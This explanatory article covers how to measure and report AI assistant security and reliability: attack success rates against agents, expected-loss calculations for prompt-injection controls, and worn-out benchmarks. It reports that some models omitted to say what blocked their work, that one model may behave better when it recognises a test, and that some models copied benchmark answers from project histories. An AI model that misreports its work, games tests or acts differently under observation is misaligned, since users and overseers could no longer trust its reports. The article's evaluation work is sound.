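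The average attack success rate was 26.9% when agents worked without a user and 41.1% when they worked with a simulated one. In the marketing tasks, it rose from 2.2% to 61.5%. Adding a user also made the conversations longer and gave the agents more chances to go wrong, so Aleksandrov and colleagues don't attribute the increase to any single cause.

With one trial per task, pass^k adds nothing to the attack success rate, because the pass rate (58.9%) is 100% minus the failure rate (41.1%). Pass^k becomes useful when trials are repeated. In a separate run with nine of the models, pass^1 was 72.2% and pass^5 was 59.6%. An attacker would therefore succeed 27.8% of the time with one attempt and at least once 40.4% of the time with five, assuming that the attempts are independent and the attacker doesn't adapt.

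If every model had the same 72.2% chance of passing each trial of every task, pass^5 would be about 20%. The actual figure of 59.6% suggests that a given model usually either resists an attack nearly every time or fails nearly every time, so engineers can look for specific weaknesses. Requiring five passes in a row also changed which tasks looked safer. Agents passed more infrastructure trials than poisoned-email trials (58.4% versus 51.5%), but they passed five in a row less often on infrastructure tasks (39.9% versus 42.9%).

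The attack success rate in DUMA-Bench counts any failed check, even in tasks that contain no attack. For example, the rate would rise if an agent mishandled a refund request from a genuine customer who had verified her identity.

### A change that an average can hide

OpenAI tests several kinds of adherence separately under the heading of alignment, which means acting as developers and users intend. Its October 2026 update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, lists tests for obeying restrictions, respecting warnings and coping with a broken search tool, among others.

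The results for GPT-6.2 show why separate tests are useful. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. But in two tests they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

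An average could have hidden this change completely. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time on each of ten tests. If the next version's failure rate falls to 3% on eight tests and rises to 13% on the other two, the average is still 5%.

A company that relies on an assistant's reports could suffer more from such omissions than from an occasional clumsy email. Suppose a buyer asks for a comparison of three offers and one file won't open. If the assistant compares the other two and presents the result as complete, the buyer may choose the wrong supplier. The company can test for this by removing a file and checking whether the assistant says so. It should track the results separately from the refund tests.

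A model's behaviour in ordinary use may change even if its score on an alignment test stays the same. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did. If a model follows rules more carefully in tests, its measured adherence rate will be too high, so the company should also check a random sample of real conversations.

A score labelled "alignment" also means little without its scoring rules. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a result from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which gave GPT-6.2 Astra 37.6% for alignment, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which the model asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz still considers the model "pretty misaligned", partly because it often loses sight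 of what the user wanted. The score and this criticism are compatible because they concern different behaviour.

### Vague rules and the cost of a judge

Test designers usually remove the contradictions that real rules contain. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build customer-service agents, checked its documents for consistency so that every result could be scored. It acknowledges that real requirements are often undocumented or contradictory, and that it doesn't measure whether an agent notices these problems.

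The company's refund policy might also say "make every effort to keep long-standing customers happy". When a customer of ten years asks for a refund on day 45, the assistant can't satisfy both rules. If the test counts a refusal as correct, it measures agreement with the engineer who wrote the answer key. The company should decide which rule takes priority, or require the assistant to pass such cases to a manager. Until then, it should leave these cases out of the adherence rate and report how many there are.

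A simple way to find vague rules is to have two people score the same 50 conversations separately. If they often disagree about a rule, the company should rewrite that rule before paying people or using a model to score it.

Some clear rules still require a judge that reads text, because breaking them leaves no trace in a database. DUMA-Bench used a language model to decide whether agents had disclosed protected details in conversation. The researchers agreed with 56 of the 60 decisions they checked by hand. The other four were unclear or wrong, mostly because an agent had behaved safely without mentioning the exact item named in the check.

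As in attack tests, a judge's false alarms add up over repeated trials. If a judge checks five rules per conversation and wrongly reports a violation in 2% of checks, an assistant that never broke a rule would get a pass^4 of only about 67% (0.98²⁰, for 20 independent checks).

A judge also takes up staff time. With 100 tasks, ten trials each and five rules, it makes 5,000 decisions per test. Checking 5% of these by hand at three minutes each takes 12.5 hours, and staff have to repeat the work whenever a new version changes how the assistant writes.

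The company can avoid much of this cost by changing the system so that following a rule leaves a record. If managers approve late refunds and team leaders approve draft emails by pressing a button, the log will contain the time of each approval. A program can then check both rules in every conversation, including real ones.

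## Turning attack rates into expected losses

Attack, leakage and adherence rates measure how often an assistant fails, but not how much a company should spend to prevent failures. One approach is to convert the rates into expected losses, the average amount an attack would cost. *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems* (Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings, 2025) did this for a small document-answering service and compared three controls by how much loss each prevented per dollar.

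### Five attacks and three controls

The service searched a document store and gave any close matches to a language model along with the user's question. If nothing matched closely, the model answered on its own. The store contained 100,000 planted lines of synthetic names and social security numbers. The model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B, is very small, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current products.

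Moulton and colleagues attacked the service with Garak, an open-source scanner that sends prompts and scores the replies automatically. They wrote their own test for leaks of personal data and used the scanner's standard settings for the other tests. In Garak, "prompt injection" means direct injection and "latent injection" means indirect injection. In divergence attacks, the attacker tried to make the model repeat a chosen string. In attack generation, a second model wrote prompts meant to provoke particular failures.

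The researchers scanned the service first with no controls and then with each control in turn. Access control kept the personal data out of the search. Redaction, using Microsoft's Presidio, replaced personal details in the documents before the model received them. An output filter, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, checked each answer against rules.

| Attack | Attempts | Successes, no control | Access control | Redaction | Output filter |
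|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Latent injection | 160 | 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 |
| Prompt injection | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Divergence | 180 | 138 | 146 | 138 | 143 |
| Attack generation | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

### From attack counts to dollars

Moulton and colleagues first turned each count into a probability with Laplace's rule. For s successes in n attempts, it gives

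probability of success = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It suits a tester who considered every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely before the test. It never produces a probability of exactly zero. For personal data, 50 successes in 50 attempts give an estimated probability of 51/52, or 0.981, and no successes in 50 attempts give 1/52, or 0.019.

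Next they set a lowest, a most likely and a highest loss for each kind of attack, using IBM's 2024 report on breach costs. They treated the loss as a triangular distribution, in which the probability rises in a straight line from the lowest loss to the most likely one and then falls in a straight line to the highest. Its average is

average loss = (lowest + most likely + highest) / 3

For personal data, the three values were $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000, which average $185,000. Multiplying this average by the probability of success gives an expected loss of about $181,400 with no control (185,000 × 51/52) and about $3,600 with access control (185,000 × 1/52).

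The researchers estimated the same averages by simulation. In each of 10,000 runs, a computer decided at random whether the attack succeeded and, if it did, drew a loss from the triangle. The results for personal data were $181,223 and $3,157, close to the hand calculation. The runs also produce a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance that the loss is greater than any given sum. If p is the probability of success and L is a sum between the most likely and the highest loss, that chance is

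p × (highest − L)² / ((highest − lowest) × (highest − most likely))

For L = $250,000, the fraction is 250,000² / (495,000 × 450,000), or 0.281, and multiplying it by 0.981 gives 28%. The same calculation gives the other points on the curve.

| Loss from one attack on personal data | No control | Access control |
|---|---|---|
| More than $50,000 | 89% | 1.7% |
| More than $100,000 | 70% | 1.4% |
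| More than $250,000 | 28% | 0.5% |
| More than $400,000 | 4.4% | 0.1% |

The last step compares the saving with the cost:

return on control = (expected loss without the control − expected loss with it) / cost of the control

The researchers assumed that every control costs $30,000 a year. Access control reduced the total expected loss by $294,746, a return of about 9.8 times its cost. A control pays for itself if its return is above 1.

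| Attack | Assumed loss (lowest, most likely, highest) | No control | Access control | Redaction | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | $5,000; $50,000; $500,000 | $181,223 | $3,157 | $3,685 | $180,077 |
| Latent injection | $1,000; $20,000; $200,000 | $73,310 | $8,856 | $73,043 | $73,048 |
| Prompt injection | $1,000; $10,000; $150,000 | $53,718 | $94 | $53,682 | $53,613 |
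| Divergence | $100; $1,000; $10,000 | $2,863 | $3,021 | $2,807 | $2,894 |
| Attack generation | $500; $5,000; $100,000 | $2,598 | $3,838 | $1,208 | $2,624 |
| Total | | $313,712 | $18,966 | $134,425 | $312,256 |
| Return on control | | – | 9.8 | 6.0 | 0.05 |

The output filter's small positive return is simulation noise. With the filter on, the attack counts were the same except for five more divergence successes, so the expected loss, calculated by hand, rises by about $100. The simulation shows a fall of $1,456 because each set of 10,000 random draws gives a slightly different result. More simulation runs would reduce this noise but add no evidence about the service, because that evidence comes from the 915 attempts per configuration.

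### How far the answer moves

The expected losses are per attack, but the cost of a control is per year. Dividing one by the other assumes that the service faces exactly one attack of each kind every year, and Moulton and colleagues don't estimate how many it actually faces. The return is proportional to the number of attacks and to the size of the losses, so an error in either changes the return by the same proportion. The table shows this for access control.

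| Attacks of each kind | Losses a tenth of those assumed | Losses as assumed | Losses ten times those assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.8 |
| One a year | 1.0 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Ten a year | 9.8 | 98 | 983 |

Access control isn't worth its cost in the top left corner, but it saves far more than it costs in the bottom right. The high figures are probably too high even if the inputs are right, because a company that lost its personnel data in one attack is unlikely to leave the same vulnerability open for nine more.

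Most of the average loss comes from the guess about the worst case. For personal data, the highest value contributes $167,000 of the $185,000 average. If the worst leak cost $5 million instead of $500,000, the average would rise to about $1.7 million, even with the same lowest and most likely losses. The curve would also change, because it is drawn on the assumption that no loss can exceed $500,000.

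The number of test attempts also affects the estimated loss. Access control stopped all 50 attempts on personal data, which gives an expected loss of about $3,600 under Laplace's rule. With 500 attempts and no leaks, the estimate for the same service would have been about $370. By the rule of three, 50 attempts without a leak are consistent with a true rate as high as about 6%, or a loss of $11,000 per attack.

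This calculation counts each attempt as a separate attack. For latent injection under access control, the probability that an attempt succeeds is 19/162, or 12%. If the outcomes were independent, an attacker who planted ten poisoned documents would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once, by the K-attempt formula. The expected loss from that attacker would be about $52,500, six times the expected loss from one attempt.

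The two controls are easy to compare because they cost the same. If their costs differed, the one with the higher return might not save the most money. For example, if redaction cost $10,000, its return would be 18, compared with 9.8 for access control, but access control would still save more after costs, about $265,000 compared with $169,000. The company should therefore compare net savings as well as returns. It also can't add the two returns together, because both controls prevent the same leak of personal data.

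Adding up the five losses can also charge for one incident twice, as when a latent injection leaks personal data.

### What the scanner counted as a success

The service could only retrieve text and answer questions, so a successful prompt injection changed what it wrote but couldn't make it send an email or a payment. The calculation still assigns each success a loss of $1,000 to $150,000. A model also fails the divergence test if it repeats a string on command, but it is hard to see how that would cost anyone $1,000.

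The scan also tests a system less thoroughly than a determined attacker would. Moulton and colleagues say they tested the controls against evolving attack techniques, but they ran each family of attacks once per configuration, with mostly standard settings. Attacks written for a particular system can succeed far more often, as they did in the government test of agent hijacking. If adapted prompt injections got past access control half the time, the expected loss from that attack would rise from $94 back to about $27,000.

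The result for personal data is more robust because the researchers modelled access control by making the records unavailable to the search, and no attacker can get an assistant to reveal a record it can't reach. Because of this setup, the test doesn't show whether a real access system would distinguish a personnel officer from a sales trainee. The researchers didn't test an authorised user as a positive control or count how many legitimate requests the access control blocked.

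It is less clear why access control stopped all 500 prompt injections, since typed instructions don't depend on the personal data. Moulton and colleagues say that access control denies or rewrites unauthorised requests before they reach the model. That could explain the result, but it would make it even more important to know how many honest requests access control would deny. Even if it stopped no injections, access control would still have a return of 5.9 from personal data alone, under the same assumptions about losses and frequency.

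### The case for money

Unlike attack success rates, expected losses take severity into account. Across all 915 attempts, redaction reduced the success rate only from 93% to 87%, but it reduced the expected loss by 57% because it stopped the most expensive attack. A director who saw only the success rates would probably reject redaction.

Estimating losses in dollars also lets a director compare this risk with unrelated ones. The $30,000 for access control could instead pay for fraud checks or a second warehouse alarm, and an attack success rate wouldn't help the director choose between them. Whoever makes the estimate has to state how much a leak costs and how often attacks occur, so the finance department can challenge both figures.

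The company could report how often attacks would have to occur for the control to pay for itself, which would be more useful than reporting a return of 9.8. With the study's losses, access control breaks even at one attack of each kind every ten years, and redaction at one every six years. A director who doesn't know whether attacks will come twice a year or twenty times may still be sure that they will come more than once a decade.

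Security teams can also rank defences without pricing them. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) scores severity on a ten-point scale designed for software flaws and gives costs only as rough levels. For one prompt-injection path, authenticating connections and restricting who could write to the system's context lowered the severity from 7.5 to 6.5. Controlling which tasks the system could carry out lowered it to 5.3, as did hardening both stages. This avoids invented dollar amounts, but a director can't tell from the scores whether a 2.2-point reduction is worth the expense.

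### Plain frequencies

The company could report: "In our October test, 3 of 100 deliberate attacks succeeded. The true figure could be 1 to 8 in 100." The range is a 95% Wilson interval. The usual formula would give a range that starts below zero, which is impossible for a success rate.

Research on health communication mostly supports this format. *Beyond Fracture Probability* reports that people consistently find "X out of 100" easier to understand than a percentage, partly because it makes clear which group the number describes. An earlier review summarised in *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* recommends rounded numbers and the same denominator throughout. The review also found that a risk seems smaller when written as 1 in 10 than as the same ratio in larger numbers. A supplier could therefore make one product's failures seem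 rarer by changing the denominator.

A frequency also needs a time period or a number of opportunities. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" over a bare chance of 10%. For the assistant, the equivalent is stating that the 100 are attacks in a test.

The range helps only some readers. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) gave 995 adults in Norway and the United States summaries of a trial on whether glasses prevent COVID-19. Between 21% and 36% of those who saw a margin of error understood the statistical uncertainty, depending on the country and wording, compared with at most 4% of those who didn't see one. The company should give the range, but someone should also explain at the meeting that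 a change from 3 to 5 successes may be due to chance.

The *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* points out that people who read "more than X" tend to imagine extreme values. If a loss curve shows a 28% chance of losing more than $250,000, directors who hear that figure may imagine losing millions, so the report should also give the highest loss in the calculation.

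These studies involved patients and the public, and company directors may be more used to figures. But the format's main weakness applies to any reader: "3 in 100" leaves out what a successful attack would cost, so a director can't tell whether it would leak a lunch menu or the payroll.

### Letter and word grades

MLCommons, an industry association, runs a family of safety tests called AILuminate and gives each system one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. Excellent requires violations in fewer than 0.1% of responses. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, by MLCommons, explains that the other grades compare the system with a reference, which combines the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system earns Good if it has 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violations as the reference.

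MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* grades a system as Good if its failure rate is between 7.7% and 23.1%. A system that fails 8 times in 100 gets the same grade as one that fails 23 times, although the second fails almost three times as often. One more failure in 100 would lower the second system's grade to Fair.

A system's grade can also change because the reference changes. The published limits imply that the reference fails about 15.4% of the time, so a system that fails 12% of the time is graded Good. If better open models lowered the reference's failure rate to 7%, the same system would fail 1.7 times as often as the reference and drop to Fair. A changing reference may suit a buyer who wants to keep up with the market, but not a company tracking its own assistant from year to year.

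Grades do make a large pattern easy to see. Of 39 systems, 35 received a lower grade when testers added jailbreak techniques, and none scored above Good. But the results don't name the systems, and MLCommons warns that its evaluator's error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". In February MLCommons (2026) announced plans for a risk label for decision-makers and non-specialists, which will have the same problem.

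Readers may also disagree about what a word means. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies of words such as "rare" and "common" (*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*). Average interpretations of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, while European guidelines for drug labels use the word for risks between 0.01% and 0.1%. In 10 of 12 samples, most people preferred numbers, either alone or with words. Ancker, Benda and colleagues consider the evidence on preferences weak (*How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*), so the disagreement about meaning is the better reason to print the failure rate beside the grade.

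In the return-on-control study, 18 of 160 latent injections succeeded despite access control. This result looks very different in each of the three formats.

| Format | Result | What the reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $8,900 expected loss per attack | How much depends on the assumed losses |
| Plain frequency | 11 in 100 test attacks succeeded; could be 7 to 17 | What a success would cost |
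| Grade | Good, if AILuminate's jailbreak limits applied | Whether 8 or 23 in 100 succeeded |

For a spending decision, the company should report the frequency first and then the expected loss as a range, next to the assumed number of attacks. A grade is enough for shortlisting suppliers.

### What EU law requires

Paragraph 3 of the EU AI Act's *Article 15* requires the instructions for a high-risk AI system to declare its levels of accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics". The article doesn't specify which metrics are relevant or what the denominator should be. It leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

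Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour, and it lists threats such as poisoned training data. But it requires suppliers to declare metrics only for accuracy, so they don't have to publish an attack success rate or an expected loss. Under the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, suppliers should present performance figures clearly and without misleading statements. A confabulation rate with no stated denominator would be unlikely to meet that standard.

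These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include some used in employment, education and credit assessment. The date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

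An assistant that only answers questions about the staff handbook is probably not a high-risk system, but one that ranks job applicants probably is. A company that buys either before December 2027 will have to ask for the accuracy figures in the contract, and can also ask for the number of test attacks and how many succeeded.

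## Measures that were withdrawn or replaced

A buyer who writes an accuracy figure into a contract needs to know whether the test behind it still works. In late 2025 Vectara replaced the test set behind its confabulation leaderboard, and in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting a well-known coding test. Nobody has formally withdrawn the automated scores for how consistent a model's answers are, but a study comparing them with people's judgements gives good reason not to rely on them alone.

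### Vectara's harder test set

Vectara, which sells tools for answering questions from documents, runs a leaderboard for which each model summarises a set of articles. Vectara's detection model, HHEM, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The test measures groundedness, meaning whether the article supports the summary, rather than whether the summary is true.

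The old test for Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories, and Vectara calculated hallucination rates from the 831 that every model had summarised. In August 2025 the leaderboard listed 30 models with rates between 0.6% and 2.2%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 1.4%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was more than two years older, scored 1.9%. By the usual formula, the 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from about 0.6% to 2.2%, which covered the rates of all 30 models. Comparing the models document by document would have been somewhat more precise, but the test was clearly saturated. The press still reported tiny differences as news. TechRadar's headline *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* matches a leaderboard difference of 1.4% against 1.5%, or about one summary in 831.

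Vectara cited this clustering as a reason for the change. The new set has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, such as a technical manual for an electronic device. The larger number of articles alone cuts the margin of error to about a third of what it was.

| Model | Old set, August 2025 | New set, late 2025 |
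|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning) or 4.9% (minimal) | Over 10% (setting not stated) |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Over 10% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from 44th place to first, which may be partly because Vectara left out models that it thought few people still used. But gpt-oss-120b had a lower hallucination rate than Flash-Lite on the old set and at least three times its rate on the new one, so the order of those two models did reverse. A company choosing between them in August would have had little evidence, and that evidence favored gpt-oss-120b.

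Vectara changed the prompt and the denominator as well as the articles. Under the new prompt, a summary can be at most 20% of the article's length and the model must not infer anything. Each model's rate now covers only the articles it summarised. Because models can decline hard articles, Vectara's chart of the best 25 includes only models that summarised at least 95% of the articles. Rates were higher on complex articles and generally higher on long ones, so harder material probably explains much of the increase, but the published figures don't show how much.

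Vectara kept an automated judge, and a larger test set doesn't correct a judge's errors. Tamber et al. (2025), a team from Vectara and elsewhere, discuss the limits of automated detection and propose FaithJudge, a judge guided by human annotations. Vectara also sells HHEM and a product that corrects hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in a test that produces high hallucination rates. That interest doesn't make the rates wrong, but a buyer should want someone outside Vectara to check HHEM against human labels.

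### The coding test that OpenAI stopped reporting

OpenAI published unusually detailed reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that measures capability rather than security. The benchmark has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug description and the unrepaired code, and it passes if its repair satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier set and keeping those that seemed sound.

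The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

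Some hidden tests were too narrow. In one problem, they required a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used a different name failed. Other tests were too broad. One description covered a single bug, but the tests checked fixes for three.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 problems that were audited. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, and this is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. If no model could fairly pass those 82, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. To score any higher, a model would have to pass problems that a good engineer would fail.

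GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes. To look for leaked answers more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Because GPT-5 had the answers, a second model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

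All three models reproduced material they could hardly have guessed. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one problem from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem's description and fix when given only the problem's ID. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers in training. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate.

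OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Engineers also reviewed the 286 tasks, with five assigned to each, and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). In one broken task, the description asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two.

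A model can score 80.3% on a benchmark with about 30% broken tasks because some of the broken tasks are too easy to pass. The reviewers found tests that would accept an incomplete repair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had also cheated by copying the correct repair from the project's record of past changes. Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index of coding agents for this reason. The swap raised the score of OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, from 65 to 76 and moved it ahead of a rival, although the agent had not changed.

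### Consistency scores and people's judgements

A consistency score estimates how closely a model's answers to the same prompt agree in meaning. Security teams can use it as a warning. For example, a system that sorts security alerts could pass a case to a person whenever its answers vary too much. The warning is useful only if the score drops when a person would say the answers differ.

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, tested this with 100 prompts, half from a set of questions about short stories and half from real conversations with chatbots. Three small open models answered them, with ten answers to each prompt. This gave 45 pairs of answers per prompt and 4,500 in all, of which 2,938 were unique. The researchers recruited 2,976 people, who each rated five pairs on a six-point scale for how similar the two answers were in meaning.

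At least five people rated each pair. The researchers removed the highest and lowest ratings and averaged the rest. An answer's consistency is its average similarity to the other nine answers, and a prompt's consistency is the average consistency of its ten answers.

They then compared these results with existing automated scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put all the pairs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Some of the automated scores count shared words, so "you get sixteen weeks of leave" and "you get sixty weeks of leave" would score as very similar. Others compare numerical representations of meaning.

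| Model and prompts | Lowest correlation among four scores | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, story questions | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Llama, real conversations | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Gemma, story questions | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Gemma, real conversations | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Mistral, story questions | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Mistral, real conversations | 0.51 | 0.57 |

No score was best for every model. The scores matched people's ratings fairly well on the story questions researchers usually use, at least for two of the models. They matched less well on real conversations, which are closer to what a company needs. Averaging over ten answers helped, and the best existing score then reached about 0.8, but Wu and colleagues still consider this too weak to replace human raters.

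That verdict may be a little harsh. After the highest and lowest ratings were removed, most averages were based on only about three people, and noise in the ratings lowers the correlation that even a perfect score could reach. But a correlation of 0.8 doesn't show whether an alert set at a particular value would catch the right cases, because it describes only the order of the results.

The researchers propose combining 16 figures calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to each token as it writes. This combination reached 0.82, against 0.81 for the best existing score, which is no real improvement in accuracy, but it needs only one answer instead of ten. However, it requires access to the model's internal figures, which many commercial suppliers don't provide, and the study covered only small models and mostly short answers. Wu and colleagues mainly recommend using human ratings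 more often and testing on real prompts.

In *The Case for LLM Consistency Metrics in Cybersecurity (and Beyond)*, Omer Akgul, one of the researchers, still recommends that security teams track consistency live, as one safeguard among several. He advises them to compare the score with human judgements periodically, especially after a major model update or a move to a new subject.

### Routine checks for worn-out tests

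These cases show four reasons to withdraw a measure: saturation, faulty items, leaked answers, and a mismatch between the score and what people care about. The company can check for each without an audit as large as OpenAI's.

To check for saturation, the company can count the failures that remain. If the assistant fails 5 of 200 handbook questions, the next version can improve only on those five, and even passing all five with no new failures would be weak evidence of improvement. If changes were equally likely in either direction, all five would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% significance threshold. With six failures, the probability is 3.1%. Once fewer than six failures remain, the company should add harder questions.

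To find faulty questions, two people who know the subject should review all the questions the assistant fails in every run and a random sample of those it passes. The sample can catch questions where the key is wrong and the assistant gives the same wrong answer, which a review of failures would miss. When the reviewers correct the key, they should also rescore answers from earlier versions of the assistant, which requires the company to have stored the answers and not just the scores.

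If answers have leaked, the assistant will do better on old questions than on new ones. To check for this, the company could write 50 new questions of the same kind every few months and compare the results. If the assistant gets 95% of the old questions right and 80% of the new ones, it may have had access to the old answers, or the new questions may be harder, so someone should compare the two sets. With only 50 new questions, a gap of less than about ten points could easily be chance. The company should also make sure that the answer key isn't in the document store that the assistant searches, since the assistant could copy answers from it.

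Keeping a test private reduces leaks but makes its faults harder to find. Vectara doesn't publish its new test articles, so outsiders can't check them the way OpenAI's engineers checked SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI suggests protecting published test sets with passwords and planting markers in them so that developers can remove the material from training data. A company testing its own assistant can limit access to the questions and have someone outside the engineering team review them.

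Detecting a mismatch between a score and what it is meant to measure requires human ratings. If a company raises an alert whenever a consistency score falls below 0.8, staff could rate 25 pairs of answers that scored just below 0.8 and 25 that scored just above. If many of the lower pairs mean the same thing, the threshold is too high. If many of the upper pairs contradict each other, the threshold is too low or the score is measuring the wrong thing. Staff should also rate some randomly chosen pairs, because the worst errors may be far from the threshold.

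### Running the old and new tests side by side

Replacing a test interrupts the record of scores over time. Suppose scores on the company's old handbook test are close to the maximum, so the company introduces a harder test with 400 questions and runs both for two quarters.

| Quarter | Assistant version | Errors on the old test | Errors on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 14 of 200 (7%) | – |
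| Second | 2 | 8 of 200 (4%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| Third | 3 | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 36 of 400 (9%) |
| Fourth | 4 | – | 28 of 400 (7%) |

If the company had switched tests in the third quarter without an overlap, the reported error rate would have risen from 4% to 9%, and the directors would have thought that the assistant had become much worse. The overlap shows that version 3 did better than version 2 on both tests. The new test was worth having because its fall from 60 errors to 36 probably isn't chance, while the old test's fall from 8 to 5 could easily be.

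The two lines can't be joined by adding a fixed number of points to the old rates, because the gap between the tests differs by version. Version 2 scored 4% on the old test and 15% on the new one, a gap of 11 points, but the gap for version 3 is only 6.5 points. Vectara's results vary even more. Its change of test set added 0.4 points to the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and more than 7 to the rate for gpt-oss-120b. The chart should therefore show two separate lines that overlap, with a note on what changed. The overlap needs at least two versions scored on both tests, because a single version can't show whether the scores move in the same direction.

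The company can also extend the new line to earlier dates by running old versions of the assistant on the new test, much as Vectara re-evaluated many of the models from its previous leaderboard. It should do this before the supplier stops offering the old model.

Scores from different dates may not be comparable even when the questions stay the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes that in February 2026 the group significantly upgraded the software through which models work on the problems. Any comparison across that date mixes progress in the models with progress in the software. Changing the judge, the prompt or the number of attempts causes the same problem, so these changes also call for an overlap period in which both the old and new setups are run.

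### When to keep the old test

Epoch AI still lists SWE-bench Verified but labels it "Flawed". Whether to keep listing an old test, even with a label like this, depends on why it needed replacing.

| Reason for replacement | What to do with the old test |
|---|---|
| Saturation | Keep it as a check for regression (a loss of performance after an update) |
| Faulty items | Repair or remove them, rescore stored answers, and keep the rest |
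| Leaked answers | Stop using it as evidence of ability; a failure may still be worth investigating |
| Mismatch with what people care about | Drop it, unless human ratings show that it works for a narrower purpose |

A test too saturated to show further improvement can still detect a decline. Suppose the assistant normally fails about two of the 200 old questions per run, or 1%. The company could investigate whenever the assistant fails six or more. If nothing has changed and the failures are independent, that would happen by chance in fewer than 2% of runs. If an update raised the true failure rate to 5%, it would happen in more than 90% of runs.

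A leaked test is less useful as a regression check because a model can pass by recalling answers after losing the ability to work them out. A saturated test that stays in use as a regression check should come out of the directors' report, because a score that stays at 99% for two years gives them nothing to decide. They need to hear about it only when it triggers an investigation.

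## A worked selection of four measures from a long list

Even after a company drops tests that are no longer useful, it usually has more metrics than it can act on. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, lists about fifty in an appendix to its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025). The guide presents them as "core metrics that every organization should start with" but leaves advice on thresholds to later work, so a company that adopted the whole list would still not know which results should worry it.

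Suppose the company chooses sixteen of these metrics for its assistant and puts the October results on a dashboard. These results and all later figures for the assistant are invented.

| Heading in the guide | Candidate | October result |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Tokens processed | 41 million |
| Governance | Tests completed | 120 a week |
| Governance | Guardrail policies (rules in the filters) | 34 |
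| Adversarial attacks | Attack success rate | 12 of 300 |
| Adversarial attacks | Detection rate | 240 of 300 |
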